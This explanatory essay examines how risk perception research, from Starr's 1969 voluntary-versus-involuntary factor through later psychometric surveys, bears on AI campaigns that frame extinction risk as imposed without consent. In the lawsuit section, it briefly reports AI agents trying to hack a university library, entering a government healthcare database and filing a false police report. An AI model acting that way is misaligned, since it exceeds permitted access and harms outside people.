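# Involuntary risk and AI: what risk perception research predicts about messages based on consent

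## What is an imposed risk, and how do AI campaigns use the idea?

Risk perception research studies how people judge dangers, including which ones frighten them, which ones they tolerate, and why their judgments often differ from accident statistics. Much of it grew out of disputes over nuclear power and industrial chemicals in the 1960s and 1970s. One of its oldest claims is that people tolerate far more danger when they choose it than when someone else imposes it on them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated the difference at a factor of roughly 1,000. Campaigners against advanced AI now appeal to the same intuition when they argue that a few companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a danger that nobody agreed to.

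A risk is a chance of harm, and its size depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wrote the guide *Risk* for a committee of the US National Research Council. In it, he uses "hazard" to mean any activity or technology that produces a risk, and adds that hazards often produce benefits too.

A voluntary risk is one that a person chooses to take and could avoid without much hardship. Skiing is the usual example, because nobody has to ski and a skier can stop. An involuntary risk, or imposed risk, is one that a person bears because of other people's decisions, with no practical way to opt out. The usual example is living near a nuclear reactor. A utility chose the site and a regulator approved it, and nearby residents get electricity but also bear the risk.

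Perceived risk, which is how risky people judge something to be, is easily confused with acceptable risk, the level of risk at which they would ask for no further safety measures. A skier may think skiing quite dangerous and want nothing done about it. The family by the reactor may agree with the engineers that a meltdown is very unlikely and still demand a thicker containment wall. So a message could, in principle, change what risk people will accept without changing their estimate of the danger.

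Fischhoff also warns that "voluntary" looks like a technical term but, like "risk" and "benefit", has ethical values built into its definition. For example, an analyst who counts the reactor's neighbours as volunteers because they could have moved has already taken a position on what people owe one another.

### Choice comes in degrees

Few real risks are as clearly voluntary as skiing. A driver chooses the trip and controls the car, but in much of the United States there is no other way to get to work, and a good part of the danger comes from other drivers. An airline passenger buys the ticket freely but has no control over the flight, and if her parents live across an ocean, the alternative to flying is hardly seeing them. A miner signs a contract and may earn extra for the danger, but how freely he accepted the risk depends on whether he could find other work nearby and whether the company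 told him about the dust. At the other extreme, ordinary people have no choice at all about an asteroid on course for Earth.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used cases like this to argue that voluntariness is a matter of degree. He says people who call a risk involuntary usually mean that those who bear it did not know about it, or that avoiding it would have been very difficult or expensive. By that standard, the reactor's risk is less involuntary than it first looks, because the family can see the cooling towers and could sell the house, though probably at a loss.

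An imposed risk requires someone who imposes it. An asteroid strike is the extreme case of a risk people don't choose, but "imposed" is an odd word for it because nobody causes it.

Where AI falls on this scale depends on the danger. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is fairly close to skiing, since the user can close the window and call a doctor. Extinction belongs next to the asteroid, since it would kill people who have never opened a chatbot along with the heaviest users, and nobody could escape by moving. Unlike the asteroid, however, AI is being built by identifiable companies. Campaigners use both the lack of escape and the fact that particular companies are responsible.

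### What "without consent" can mean

People who call a risk "imposed" may mean that they never chose it, that they cannot get out of it, or that they have no say in the collective decision that created it. These three complaints often occur together, which makes them hard to tell apart.

| Case | Did the person choose it? | Can the person opt out? | Does the person have a say in the collective decision? |
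|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | Yes | Yes, at once | Hardly matters |
| Driving to work | Mostly | Often only at high cost | Yes, through traffic and vehicle law |
| A dangerous job | Yes, if other work exists | By quitting | Some, through unions and safety law |
| Living near a reactor | Sometimes | By moving house | Yes for citizens, no for people across a border |
| An asteroid | No | No | Only over attempts to deflect it |
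| Extinction caused by AI | No | No | Only through governments |

Suppose a town votes to accept a reactor, and one resident votes against it. She did not choose the risk, and she may not be able to afford to leave, but she did have a say. People in Luxembourg who live near Cattenom, a French nuclear plant, can move, but they have no vote on French energy policy. A miner who took the job willingly may have run up debts that keep him in it.

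The distinction matters because each complaint calls for a different remedy. People who never chose a risk can be asked, but people who are stuck with it need a way out. No company or government can offer a way out of human extinction, so the only remedy anyone could supply for the worst AI risks is a say in the collective decision. Whether a whole public can consent to anything is a hard question. Most AI campaigns end up asking for a collective say, even when they begin with the language of personal choice.

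### A number and an accusation

Warnings about advanced AI are broadly either probability messages, which state the danger as a numerical chance, or consent messages, in which the speaker accuses AI developers of imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it. In September 2026, a clear example of the first and something close to the second came from the AI company Anthropic, about a day apart.

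Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The estimate was for the next ten years. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger called current risks low and tied the figure to a future without proper safeguards. Spread evenly over a decade, 10% comes to about 1% a year for every person alive, though if current risks are low, most of the danger must lie in the later years. A listener learns from the estimate what might happen, how likely one expert thinks it is, and by when, but not who decided to take the risk or whether anybody could have refused it.

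Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," Coxon wrote of the two companies, in a post that Hopkins (2026) quotes in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. (Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.) The last words became the headline of a report by Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Coxon accuses the companies of betting with other people's lives, but gives no figure for the size of the risk. Coxon does not use the word "consent", but the complaint makes little sense without it, since people who gamble with their own lives are taking a voluntary risk.

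The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes the point outright in *Do not accept* (2026), a campaign site written as a terms-of-service agreement. It tells visitors that AI companies are deciding their future and have "signed you up for" a list of terms. One term is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." Another is that the companies cannot stop, because someone else might build it first. The line "You don't have to accept this" follows each term, and visitors can add their names at the end. In *rcc's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive making the same argument: "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it."

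The format of MIRI's page borrows from personal choices such as clicking "accept" on a website's terms, which most people have done without reading them. Someone who declines those terms avoids being bound by them, but signing MIRI's page leaves the signer's risk unchanged, because the signature is a petition for a collective decision.

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, asks for that decision directly. Its open letter calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and there is "strong public buy-in" (Fortune, October 22, 2025). "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, in the announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). He added that the institute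 had asked and that people found it unacceptable.

In a US opinion poll, 64% of respondents wanted superintelligence held back until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who don't support unregulated development don't necessarily oppose a race, and the 95% would include anyone who had no opinion.

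Other groups care much more about the public having a say in AI than about extinction. Ekō, an online campaign group, collects signatures through Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), promising that more signatures make it harder for "a few billionaires to decide humanity’s future without us". In Britain, Pull The Plug objects on its *About Us* page to "undemocratic control of AI" and asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies whose decisions would be binding. Its members say they are not against AI, and the worries they list are about industries, communities and the environment. Fischhoff observed that in many controversies the risk is a side issue, which people use to argue about who benefits or who holds political power. Pull The Plug fits that description well. A message based on consent can work as a complaint about power even for people who don't think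 about AI catastrophe.

The two kinds of message also mix. An early version of *Do not accept* put the statistic "38–51 of every 100 AI researchers" under the term about killing everyone. It came from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and it is the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The range reflects different wordings of the question. This is a much weaker claim than "very likely". If the site does win people over, the mix will also make it impossible to tell from its success whether the accusation or the number persuaded them.

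### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). A day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

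*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs, presents AI as an imposed danger throughout its opening. The plaintiffs write that the companies are developing a technology that poses "catastrophic risks to the public" and that the companies "cannot protect the public" from it. Most of the incidents at the start of the complaint involve outsiders, who had not taken on the risk by signing up for a chatbot. AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

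However, the word "consent" does not appear in those opening paragraphs. One likely reason is that the plaintiffs chose to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and does not require a plaintiff to show that the public never agreed to them. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves.

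The plaintiffs rely heavily on the defendants' own numbers. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint describes the odds that the companies give as "terrifying and intolerably high", a phrase that conveys both fear and a judgment that the risk is unacceptable. These odds also become evidence of blame, because a company that publishes them and carries on cannot claim it was unaware of the risk, whereas the same 25% estimate from a disinterested forecaster would only convey a probability.

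### What a message might change

None of this shows that such accusations persuade anyone. The commenter rcc, who quoted MIRI's chief executive, doubted that the campaign's film would work on people new to the subject. rcc said that it never explains why superintelligence would lead to extinction, and that nearly everyone already agrees extinction would be bad. Another commenter, Caleb Biddulph, thought the film was fine, partly because many people already distrust AI companies.

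The two had different effects in mind. rcc was asking whether a viewer would come to believe the danger is real. Distrust could make the same viewer furious with the companies without changing that belief. Other viewers might be frightened and do nothing, or feel calm and vote for a ban. The first question, then, is whether telling people that a danger is imposed on them affects them differently from giving them a number. If it does, the second is whether it changes their fear, their estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, their anger at the developers, or their support for rules.

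## What did Chauncey Starr find in 1969, and does his factor of 1,000 hold up?

The best-known figure for how much more people object to imposed risks comes from *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, an article Starr published in *Science* in 1969, when he was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He used accident statistics, rather than people's opinions, to try to find out how safe a technology has to be before the public will accept it.

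Researchers call this approach revealed preference because it infers what people accept from what they have done, rather than from their answers to a questionnaire. For risk, the inference needs a strong assumption. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe Starr as assuming that society had found, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If that is right, the number of deaths from commercial flying is roughly what the public thinks is acceptable given the benefits of flying.

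Starr stated two assumptions in his article, which Otway and Cohen quote in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). The first was that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns of deaths from technology. The second was that the preferences behind those patterns were "sufficiently enduring to permit their use for predictive purposes".

### From death tolls to two curves

Starr measured risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure. If 1,000 people each ski for 100 hours in a season and one of them dies, that is one death in 100,000 person-hours. This unit lets us compare a weekend sport with a power grid, but a risk that is 1,000 times greater per hour can be much less than 1,000 times greater over a year. If skiing is 1,000 times as risky per hour as a danger that is present day and night, someone who skis for 88 of the year's 8,760 hours runs only about ten times as much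 risk from skiing as from that danger over the year.

Starr measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For a sport, he used what the average participant spent on it. For electric power, he estimated how much of the national income depended on it. These measures are quite different, which matters when judging his factor of 1,000.

Starr then plotted each activity on a chart, with benefit along the bottom and risk up the side. The scales were logarithmic, so a tenfold increase covered the same distance anywhere on an axis, whether from $200 to $2,000 or from $1,000 to $10,000. He drew one curve for the voluntary activities and another for the involuntary ones.

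### What Starr concluded

At the same level of benefit, the voluntary curve lay about three orders of magnitude above the involuntary one. Starr inferred that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The factor applies only to activities with equal benefits, a condition that is easy to lose when people repeat the figure.

He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. Under that rule, people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit, and 1,000 times the risk for ten times the benefit. Starr saw this pattern in both curves and in mining, where accident rates seemed to rise with about the cube of the hourly wage.

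Starr also called disease "a psychological yardstick" for judging other risks. If one person in 100 dies of disease each year, the risk is about one death in 876,000 person-hours. Starr charted the growth of motoring and commercial flying, and found that more people took part as the risk fell. The risk from motor vehicles had levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. Since nearly everyone travelled by car by then, he thought this level probably reflected society's true judgment of how much danger was acceptable for the benefit.

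### An early objection, and Starr's own caveats

In January 1970, within months of Starr's article, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg used his newspaper column to attack its calculation about nuclear power. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and treated that toll as one society had accepted. If a nuclear accident caused ten fatal cancers, a reactor that had one every two and a half years would match that toll. Its owners would need it to run for about 30 years between such accidents to justify their investment, so on this reckoning they would require more safety for financial reasons than the public did.

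Lederberg thought these were the wrong questions. Nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and the calculation left out fetal injuries and genetic mutations. He also pointed to a difference that no death toll would measure. He could lower his own risk from ordinary electricity by paying extra for safe wiring and teaching his family to be careful. With nuclear power, he wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate."

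Starr answered on January 16 in a letter from UCLA (1970). He told Lederberg that he had described a historical balance, and had not tried to "establish or advocate social value criteria" or used the analysis to argue for nuclear power. He had stressed that the work was approximate and exploratory. He had counted only deaths, which were one of several social costs, because this was the first phase of what should be a fuller study. Starr said the point about safe wiring had no bearing on his comparison of power stations, since people use electricity at home in the same way whatever generates it. It did bear on the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure, which he called a principal point of the article.

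People who cite the factor of 1,000 ought to mention these caveats, but the caveats don't fully answer the objection. If past preferences are durable enough to predict future ones, as Starr assumed, a planner can use them to set a target for the next technology. A description of what society has tolerated then starts to serve as a standard for what it should tolerate.

### The same data, fitted again

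The most damaging check of Starr's results used his own data. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen, working on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, had noticed that other writers were treating the results almost as laws of human behaviour. They wondered how such messy data could yield such neat mathematics, so they took Starr's data and methods as given and tried to reproduce his results.

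Otway and Cohen began with the miners. Starr had compared accident rates with total wages, but most of a miner's wage pays for the work and would be due even if the mine were perfectly safe. In 1967, basic pay in American soft-coal mining was about $2.00 an hour. When they subtracted basic pay and compared accident rates with the rest of the wage, the relationship was roughly linear instead of cubic.

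An invented example shows how a subtraction can do that. Suppose one mine pays $2.70 an hour and another, with twice the accident rate, pays $3.40. The second mine's total wage is 26% higher, and 1.26 cubed is about 2, so risk appears to rise with the cube of pay. Subtracting the basic $2.00 from each wage leaves 70 cents and $1.40 as the payment for danger, so that payment doubles when the risk doubles.

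Even the straight-line relationship may be partly due to chance or other causes. Small coal mines had more accidents than large ones but generally paid less. Connolly and Mazur, whose work Otway and Cohen cite, added other kinds of mining and more American states to the wage data, and concluded that the data did not seem to justify a cube law "or any relationship".

A single factor of 1,000 can hold only if the two curves have the same slope. On a chart with logarithmic scales, risk that rises with some power of benefit appears as a straight line, and the power determines how steep the line is. If both lines rise with the cube of benefit, they are parallel and the ratio between them is the same everywhere. With different slopes, the ratio depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured.

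The slopes did differ. The line that best fitted Starr's voluntary activities had a power of 1.8, well short of a cube.

The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Floods and earthquakes bring no benefit that anyone could price, and Starr had assigned them none, so their position on the benefit scale was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left that point out and fitted a line to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. This means people would accept 64 times the risk for twice the benefit, compared with eight times under Starr's cube rule.

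With powers of 1.8 and 6, the ratio of acceptable voluntary risk to acceptable involuntary risk falls as benefit grows, in inverse proportion to benefit raised to the power of 4.2. The table shows how fast it falls if the ratio is 1,000 at some starting level of benefit, chosen only for illustration.

| Benefit, as a multiple of the starting level | Ratio if both lines rise with the cube | Ratio with powers of 1.8 and 6 |
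|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 54 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.16 |

The lines cross at a little over five times the starting benefit. Beyond that point, they imply that people accept imposed risks more readily than chosen ones, which hardly anyone believes. This suggests that the data can't support any single ratio, and Otway and Cohen call a numerical relationship based on them speculative. They fitted the lines only as an impartial test of the cube law, not to establish a sixth-power law, and warned that with so few points, moving one could change the fitted line drastically.

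### One point, moved by a factor of ten

Electric power shows how much an estimate of benefit could change with the method used. Starr reasoned that national income rises and falls with energy use and that about 35% of American energy went into making electricity. From this he put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of national output per head. Otway and Cohen instead used the official figure for the combined output of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries, which was $25 billion, or only about $100 per person.

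Under the cube law, a tenfold difference in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, which is the entire gap that Starr reported. If the electricity point sat on his involuntary curve at $1,000, then moving it to $100 and redrawing the curve through it at the same slope would raise that curve by a factor of 1,000, up to the voluntary one. The points for cars and planes would not have moved, so the gap may still be real, but one debatable choice about one point could matter as much as the difference between choosing a risk and having it imposed.

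Otway and Cohen did not say which figure was right. The $100 figure is closer to the way Starr treated skiing, since he valued sports by what people spent on them. It is surely too low as an estimate of what people would lose without electricity, because most households would pay far more than their current bill to keep it. But spending also understates the value of skiing, since a keen skier would pay far more than the price of a lift pass.

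His sorting of activities is just as debatable. Starr put motor vehicles and commercial aviation on the involuntary curve, although many people would say they choose to drive or fly. There is a case for his decision, because a commuter without a bus service has little real choice. But if driving is voluntary, it belongs on the other curve, and the involuntary curve is left with only two points that Starr did not place arbitrarily. Those two points could not test the curve, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

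### What accident records leave out

More data would solve some of these problems, but even perfect accident records would not show what people knew about the danger, why they put up with it, or whether anyone had asked for their consent.

In the mid-1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported an experiment in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* on how well people know which causes of death are more common. They gave college students 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair was more common and by how much. Strokes killed almost twice as many Americans as all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes, and on average they judged accidents to be about 25 times as common. Asthma killed 920 times as many people as botulism, a gap nearly as large as Starr's factor, and only 59% got the order right. The students had no trouble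 with many other large gaps, so they were not simply guessing. They tended to overestimate how common a cause was if they had come across it in the news or in their own lives.

People who are this wrong about a danger can tolerate it for years without having accepted it in any useful sense. People can also demand expensive protection against something that rarely kills. In both cases, accident records reflect the actual risk, but the public was reacting to the risk it imagined.

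Floods show how misleading the records can be. The US government had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936, but average yearly losses had kept rising. According to Slovic and colleagues, dams apparently gave residents a false sense of security, so they built more on the floodplain, and when a rare flood overwhelmed a dam, the damage was catastrophic. Many Americans seem to have thought the dams had dealt with the problem, but an analyst who inferred preferences from losses alone would conclude that they had become more willing to live with floods.

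Starr's analysis also leaves out people's reasons for taking a risk. His disease yardstick depended on the idea that people took up motoring as it became safer. But Otway and Cohen found that over the same decades, Americans' disposable income per person grew about fourfold after inflation, while participation in motoring grew about sevenfold. Perhaps more people drove because more could afford a car. Starr had not claimed that falling risk caused the growth, but his charts could easily give that impression. People also take risks for prestige or other social rewards, and then the chance of dying may hardly affect the decision.

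Low death rates also don't necessarily reflect what the public would tolerate. Starr himself gave the best reason for doubt in his UCLA letter, where he quoted a line from his article saying that protecting a major investment may be "a more demanding safety constraint than social acceptability". He had nuclear plants in mind, but other owners of expensive equipment have the same incentive. If a company makes its power station safe because it can't afford to lose it, the low death toll is partly due to the company's finances. The toll would be the same whether the public would have tolerated more deaths or wanted even fewer.

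It is hard to tell from a death toll whether people agreed to the risk. A factory that kills one neighbour every ten years produces the same statistics whether the town voted for it, the residents took cheap houses beside it knowing the risk, or nobody had told them what it made. Those differences are central to a dispute about consent. People killed in traffic likewise include drivers who enjoy speed and children who were walking to school, and Starr's method combines their deaths into one rate that society has supposedly accepted.

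The method also can't cover every danger. A society can settle on a balance by trial and error only if it survives its errors and has enough of them to learn from. Accident records therefore help little with a disaster that has never happened, and not at all with one that nobody would survive. Slovic and colleagues described people as learning essentially by trial and error, and left open whether they could change that habit in the nuclear age, when mistakes might be catastrophic.

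### How later writers used the figure

Starr may still have been right about the direction of the effect. Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding a risk appeared to play an important part in whether people accept it. They disputed his number and the confidence that others placed in it, and complained that other authors cited Starr often, frequently without his qualifications.

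In the early 1980s, Slovic and colleagues repeated both the cube law and the factor of 1,000 in their chapter on risk perception. They said that others had debated the merits and deficiencies of Starr's approach at length and referred readers elsewhere for the details, but they did not describe the refitted curves. They did keep the condition about equal benefit. Their example of a voluntary risk was skiing, and their example of an involuntary one was food preservatives. This contrast is probably clearer than any of Starr's, but preservatives were not among his four involuntary points. A reader of the chapter could easily think that Starr had measured how people respond to chemicals in their food, when most of his evidence about imposed risk came from cars, planes and power stations.

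The same authors had good reason to be wary of the figure. Fischhoff, Slovic and others already doubted the assumptions behind revealed preference, so in 1978 they used a questionnaire to ask people what they would accept.

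## What did Slovic and his colleagues find when they asked people directly?

Expressed preferences are the answers people give when surveys ask what risks they will accept. They fill one gap in Starr's accident records, because people who had no say over a power station can still tell a researcher how safe it should be.

In their 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group they described as "generally liberal, environmentally minded". Each person judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, smoking, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. In this approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on several scales and researchers reduce the ratings to a few underlying factors.

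In August 2013, the psychologists Fox-Glassman and Weber asked 75 Americans about the same 30 activities, in nearly the same words (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The two sets of answers are therefore about as comparable as answers given 35 years apart can be.

### What the participants did

One group judged only the risks of the 30 items, and another judged only the benefits. The risk group was asked to consider the chance of dying as a consequence of each item, counting everyone affected. For electric power, that included coal miners as well as people who touch a live wire. They ranked the items, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky. The benefit group scored the items the same way, considering benefits such as jobs, money, enjoyment and health. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task".

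Both groups then judged whether each activity's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. "Acceptable" meant that more safety would not be worth what it would require. Anyone who thought an activity was too risky wrote down how many times safer it would have to become.

The researchers calculated the acceptable level of risk by dividing an item's risk score by how many times safer people wanted it to be. In 2013 the risk group gave motor vehicles an average risk score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable level of 6.3. Because each person's least risky item scored 10, this group would, on average, have accepted the risk of driving only if it fell below that of the least risky item on the list.

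The benefit group answered the same question about safety and wanted motor vehicles only 4.7 times safer, which puts the acceptable level at about 10.5. Thinking about benefits first may have made them more tolerant of risk. But the two groups did not differ reliably overall across the 30 activities, so the gap may be mostly noise.

In 1978 the participants wanted a lot of change. Half of their judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% were that its risk was acceptable, and 10% were that it could be riskier. The more risk they saw in an activity, the larger the reduction they tended to ask for. They also accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, as Starr would have predicted. The correlation was modest, at 0.42 in the risk group and 0.31 in the benefit group. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and one near 0 means that two sets of numbers show no tendency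 to rise or fall together.)

### From nine scales to two factors

Everyone also rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine other scales. Participants rated whether people take on the risk voluntarily and how much control they have, meaning how far a person can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". They rated how well the risk is known to the people exposed to it and, separately, to scientists. The other five scales covered whether the harm is immediate or delayed, whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

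Rating thirty activities on nine scales gives 270 averages, but many are redundant. For example, Slovic and colleagues note that risks rated as voluntary also tend to be rated as controllable and well known.

Factor analysis makes use of that overlap. Suppose a teacher notices that pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and that pupils who do well in French also do well in Spanish. She can describe each pupil with one score for mathematics and one for languages, and lose little information. A factor is a combined score of this kind. A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, and squaring it gives the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. The method shows which scales are correlated, but it can't show that one causes another.

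Two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in the 1978 ratings and 84% in 2013. The table gives the loadings Fox-Glassman and Weber list for both studies, with signs arranged so that a positive number always points towards the description on the left.

| Rating | 1978, first factor | 1978, second factor | 2013, first factor | 2013, second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
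| Harm is delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978, the first factor, which the researchers called technological risk, covered almost every characteristic except deadliness. The second, which they called severity, mostly reflected whether a mishap would kill. The names now used, unknown risk and dread risk, came from their later studies. Unknown risk combines newness, delayed harm and poor knowledge of the hazard. Dread risk combines gut-level fear with catastrophic and fatal outcomes, and in most later studies it also includes lack of control and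 choice.

### Why nuclear power stood out

The best-known result of this research concerns nuclear power. *Rating the Risks*, a follow-up to the League study, compared the League members with students, Active Club members, and experts. All four groups gave similar ratings on the nine scales, and they put nuclear power at or near the bad end of every one. People saw it as imposed on them, beyond their control, new, poorly understood, and able to kill large numbers of people, perhaps years later.

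The groups disagreed much more about how risky nuclear power was overall. League members and students ranked it first of the 30 hazards, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it far lower. The experts' risk scores closely followed annual death tolls and were unrelated to any of the nine scales, so the experts could agree that nuclear power was involuntary and dreaded without counting either quality as part of its risk.

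The public's fear of nuclear power was closely tied to the possibility of disaster. When the researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill if the next year were disastrous, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the following year were about 2,000,000 to 1.

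In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out that medical X-rays carry dangers of cancer and genetic damage similar to those of nuclear power, yet people do not dread X-rays in the same way and often underestimate their dangers. Radiation alone therefore doesn't explain the dread of reactors. The researchers suggest that reactors seemed uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic because people associated them with nuclear weapons. If so, part of the dread came from the technology's history, and letting a reactor's neighbours vote on it might not have removed that part.

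Slovic summarized the research in *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science* that later researchers often cite for the two factors. He wanted to help people who make safety policy anticipate how the public will react to a hazard. By then the dread factor had come to include lack of control and an unfair split between those who bear a risk and those who benefit from it. In a 1985 study by the same group, it also included lack of choice.

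Slovic and colleagues thought dread was the more important factor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. The unknown factor seemed to matter more after an accident. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths but did enormous harm to the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suspected that an accident with a poorly understood technology alarms people because they take it as a sign of more trouble to come.

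Lack of choice loads on the dread factor, but this only shows that the hazards people call involuntary tend to be the ones they dread. Dread also goes with demands for regulation. Campaigners can't conclude from these correlations that telling people a hazard was imposed on them would increase those demands, because the researchers did not tell anyone this and then measure what changed.

### How choice fared in 1978

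In the 1978 answers, voluntariness had a loading of 0.89 on the unknown factor, which means that factor accounts for about 79% of the variation in how voluntary the activities seemed. Its loading on severity was only 0.03. So the League members did group involuntary risks together, seeing them as new and poorly understood but not as noticeably deadlier than other risks.

The League members also did not think involuntary hazards were especially risky. The correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk was only 0.08, compared with about 0.65 in absolute value for dread and for the deadliness of a mishap.

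Starr's claim, however, was about acceptable risk. How much risk the League members would accept for a given benefit varied with where an activity fell on the two factors, and choice was a large part of the first factor. Their answers were therefore compatible with his double standard between voluntary and involuntary activities of equal benefit.

Slovic and his colleagues concluded that Starr had been wrong to treat choice as the key to how much risk people would accept. In their studies, familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also seemed to matter. The voluntary activities were largely the familiar ones, so it is very hard to tell from these data whether people had a double standard for voluntary and involuntary risks or for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

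### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid $3 for a task that took about 90 minutes. They removed eight people who were clearly not reading the instructions. The remaining 75 were more varied than the League members, though just over half were Democrats.

The order of the activities had hardly changed. The ranks from 1978 and 2013 correlated at 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top for risk, and food colouring was still near the bottom.

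People had become much more content with the risks, though. They judged the present level acceptable 66% of the time, up from 40%, and wanted more safety only 26% of the time. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably mainly because many of the activities had become safer, although the League members may have had stricter standards. The correlation between how large people thought a risk was and how much they wanted it reduced had also become weak, and could easily be due to chance. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet people wanted them only about 1.1 times safer. These results are a reason to doubt that frightening people will make them ask for rules.

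Choice now loaded 0.64 on unknown risk and 0.65 on dread risk, where its loading had been 0.03 in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe the dread factor as reflecting choice and control more strongly than before. That is true of the factor, but the loadings suggest that Americans had not come to dread imposed risks more.

The correlation that the factors imply between two scales is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. For involuntariness and dread in 1978, it is 0.89 × 0.67 plus 0.03 × 0.60, or about 0.61. The same calculation for 2013 gives 0.46, and Fox-Glassman and Weber measured a correlation of 0.39. If anything, the link between involuntariness and dread had weakened.

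The link between dread and ignorance changed more. In 1978 the dreaded activities tended to be ones that the people exposed knew little about, but by 2013 this was no longer so. Dread therefore dropped out of the unknown factor and became the core of the second factor. Choice had been related to both dread and ignorance all along, and it ended up split between the two factors. In 2013, for example, people still rated nuclear power the most involuntary, least controllable, newest and most dreaded of the 30 activities, but it had fallen to tenth on the unknown factor.

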